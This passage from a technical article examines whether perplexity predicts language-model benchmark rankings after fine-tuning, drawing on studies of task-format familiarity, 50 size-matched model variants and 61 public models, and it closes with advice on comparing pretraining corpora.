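Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach both mathematics and a format, so the GSM8K result alone doesn't show that familiarity was the cause. In a more convincing second experiment, the team tested the models on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in both the usual cloze format and the letter format, which lists the options.

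| Size of the gap between newer and older models | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze format | 0.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Letter format | 12.0 points | 11.4 points |
| Letter format, after fine-tuning | 1.4 points | 0.9 points |

A large gap appeared only in the letter format, although the questions were the same each time. The gap almost disappeared after fine-tuning on the MMLU training questions, whose content isn't closely similar to HellaSwag's.

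The same problem affects comparisons of pretraining data. The Pythia models, trained on the Pile, did no better than guessing on MMLU, while the Qwen 1.5 models, whose pretraining data included instructions, did much better. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose with compute in nearly the same way for both families. The families differ in more than their data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Pile, but it shows that a chance-level score can be a poor guide to what a model could learn to do.

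This could affect how well perplexity predicts downstream performance. Suppose corpus A contains many quizzes, while corpus B contains few but gives the lower perplexity.

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on general text | 16 | 15 |
| Accuracy when prompted | 45% | 28% |
| Accuracy after the same fine-tuning | 50% | 54% |

Perplexity picks the wrong corpus for a model that people will only prompt and the right one for a model that they will fine-tune.

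The choice of fine-tuning data also affects performance. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They did not test whether changing the dataset would also change how several models rank, but a difference that large makes such a change plausible.

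Their alternative needs only one labelled example. Reinforcement learning first trains the model on that example, rewarding correct answers. It then trains the model on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding responses that match the model's own most common answer. Changing the labelled example moved the MATH500 score by less than 1 point. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, accuracy was nearly the same on both, so the models had not simply adapted to particular questions.

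### Fifty variants of one model

The Google study *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) is closer to a size-matched comparison. The team trained 50 variants of the same one-billion-parameter model, each on a further 100 billion tokens. The variants therefore share an earlier stage of training, as in continued pretraining.

The variants differ in data mixture, learning rate and training objective, which is the kind of prediction that a model practises:

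- **Causal language modelling:** the model predicts each token from everything before it. Ordinary perplexity measures this skill.
- **Prefix language modelling:** the model reads the first part of a text as a whole and predicts the rest.
- **Span corruption:** the software removes stretches of text and the model fills them in.

The team fine-tuned the variants, some of which combined objectives, for three kinds of task: commonsense reasoning, question answering with retrieved documents, and closed-book question answering, in which the model must answer from its training alone. For each pair of variants, they checked whether an indicator available before fine-tuning correctly predicted which would do better afterwards. The share of wrong predictions is the pairwise error rate, which is 1 minus decision accuracy.

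The team found ordinary perplexity misleading by this test. Better single indicators included perplexity on span corruption, which measures how well a model fills in missing text, and few-shot prompting scores. The team also trained a classifier that combines several indicators to predict which of two models will do better. Their new measures cut the error rate by more than half compared with ordinary perplexity. A practical drawback is that training the classifier requires models that have already been fine-tuned and scored.

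Most of this evidence concerns objectives rather than corpora, since 35 of the 50 variants differ only in objective and learning rate. A model trained to fill in gaps gets less practice at predicting the next token, so its ordinary perplexity may be worse. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* cites earlier work in which span corruption, a gap-filling objective, helped fine-tuning. If an objective raised perplexity and also helped fine-tuning, perplexity would wrongly predict worse performance after fine-tuning, whatever the corpus.

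Two groups of six variants isolate the effect of data, because only the mixture changes within each group. One group uses causal language modelling as its objective and the other uses prefix language modelling. Together they provide 30 of the study's 1,225 possible pairs, or 90 comparisons across the three tasks. An informal tally of the published scores, excluding ties, suggests that the variant with lower perplexity did better in 36 of 86 comparisons, or about 42%.

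One mixture accounts for much of that poor result. Each group includes a variant trained on the full, unaltered mix of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. In the same tally, perplexity was right in only 1 of the 30 comparisons involving that mix, but in 35 of the other 56, or about 63%. If the test text resembled the full mix, the usual advantage on same-source text could explain why perplexity was wrong so often in those 30 comparisons.

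These figures are rough, and the comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same 12 models many times. They suggest that perplexity may be somewhat better than guessing at choosing among altered mixtures, but they do not support using it to decide whether to alter the mixture.

### Sixty-one public models

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, first released in 2025, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the idea of equal preparation to 61 public models from six families. For each of 24 benchmarks, they used LoRA to fine-tune every model on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training examples. They tried three learning rates for each model and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, leaving 1,464 fine-tuned models.

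Perplexity was measured in bits per byte on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and arXiv abstracts from 2025. All the models came out before then, so none had seen these texts in pretraining. Each collection was split into training and test parts so that perplexity could also be measured after fine-tuning on the same kind of text.

The study had to leave out the eight Gemma models because the software's method of handling long documents did not work for them. It gave Gemma-7B a score of 4.78 bits per byte on Wikipedia, compared with 1.07 for Pythia-410M, a much smaller and weaker model. An error like this could easily be mistaken for a real difference between training corpora.

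The team measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau converts directly to the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order:

$$\text{share in the same order} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}.$$

The last column below uses this formula.

| Rankings compared | Average tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two benchmarks, no fine-tuning | 0.52 | 76% |
| Two benchmarks, after fine-tuning | 0.76 | 88% |
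| Perplexity and a benchmark, no fine-tuning | 0.48 | 74% |
| Perplexity and a benchmark, both after fine-tuning | 0.74 | 87% |
| Perplexity before, benchmark after: base models | 0.78 | 89% |
| Perplexity before, benchmark after: instruction-tuned models | 0.51 | 76% |

After fine-tuning, perplexity agreed with individual benchmarks almost as well as the benchmarks agreed with each other. Tau between average perplexity on the three texts and average score on the 24 benchmarks rose from 0.55 without fine-tuning to 0.84 with it.

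The base-model result is the most useful for choosing a model to fine-tune, because it needs only the original model's perplexity. The figure is much lower for instruction-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, which tends to raise benchmark scores while making general text harder for the model to predict. The base models also include GPT-2 and Pythia models as small as 70 million parameters, while the instruction-tuned models all have at least half a billion. A group without very weak models is harder to rank, which may account for part of the drop.

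Fine-tuning made the largest difference on benchmarks whose format is unlike ordinary text. The next table gives the agreement between each benchmark and perplexity on Wikipedia.

| Benchmark | Tau, no fine-tuning | Tau, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.54 | 0.81 |
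| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.21 | 0.66 |

Choosing the most likely continuation is close to what a language model does in pretraining, and perplexity already predicted scores on such tasks fairly well. To judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, a model must give a particular label, which it may never have been trained to do. This pattern fits the explanation that models score below their ability when a task's format is unfamiliar.

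The choice of benchmarks may have raised the agreement a little. The team dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve, and another whose original ranking conflicted with those of nearly all the others. They attributed the conflict to an odd prompt.

### Why the two results differ

Differences in the tasks are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because both teams tested commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering. On NQ-Open, a closed-book benchmark, the tau between the base models' original perplexity on Wikipedia and their fine-tuned scores was 0.88, one of the highest values. Zhang and colleagues had no task with retrieved documents, but only one of the Google team's three tasks used them.

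The choice of text for measuring perplexity probably matters more. Among the base models, the average tau with fine-tuned scores was about 0.81 for Wikipedia, 0.80 for Stack Exchange and 0.73 for arXiv abstracts. Tau varied more on individual benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was 0.82 with Stack Exchange but 0.66 with Wikipedia. Unlike in the Paloma experiment, the perplexity ranking from every text clearly agreed with the model ranking on every benchmark. When models differ this much, almost any reasonable text can separate the strong ones from the weak ones.

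The choice of models is therefore the most likely explanation. The 61 public models are not matched for size. According to Zhang and colleagues' training figures, Pythia-70M was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion, with more than 5,000 times as much compute. Even models of similar size were trained on very different amounts of data. Pythia-6.9B was trained on 300 billion tokens and Qwen1.5-7B on 4 trillion.

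A single factor explained 70% of the variation in scores across models and benchmarks before fine-tuning and 86% after. This factor rose with pretraining compute, so much of the agreement between perplexity and scores probably reflects compute rather than the choice of corpus, as in other pools of mixed models. A better corpus might also raise the factor, but the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of a larger compute budget.

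The Google variants are equal in size and added training, but most differ in objective, which researchers comparing corpora would keep fixed. Neither study shows whether perplexity predicts performance after fine-tuning across many corpora under one objective. Fine-tuning the 25 sets of *DataDecide* models on the same task data would be a much better test.

### Choosing a corpus for fine-tuning or prompting

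Someone who plans to fine-tune the chosen model should compare the corpora after fine-tuning. They can train a small model on each corpus, then fine-tune each model on the same examples from the intended task, trying the same few learning rates. The fine-tuning takes little extra compute. The multiple-choice training set that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used has about 30 million tokens, so three passes over it add less than 0.1% to a pretraining run of 100 billion tokens.

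Perplexity before fine-tuning can still help to rule out a corpus whose perplexity is much higher than the others', provided the test text does not come from one of the candidate corpora. It should not be used to choose between corpora with similar perplexity. Scores after fine-tuning may also be close, as they were in the Korean experiment. If the gap is small, fine-tuning should be repeated with several different seeds. If the gap is still within the noise, cost or licensing may be a better reason to choose one corpus over another.

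Someone who will only prompt the model should compare the corpora without fine-tuning first. Familiarity with questions, instructions or long prompts helps a model that is used this way, and fine-tuning would hide that advantage. Shin and colleagues found that perplexity predicted few-shot scores poorly, so the comparison should use the prompts, number of examples and answer format intended for the finished model.

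Many developers give a model general instruction training and then let people prompt it. To compare corpora for this use, they can train a small model on each corpus, give every model the same instruction training, and test them with ordinary prompts. Any perplexity comparison should be made before the instruction training, which can raise perplexity while making the model more useful.
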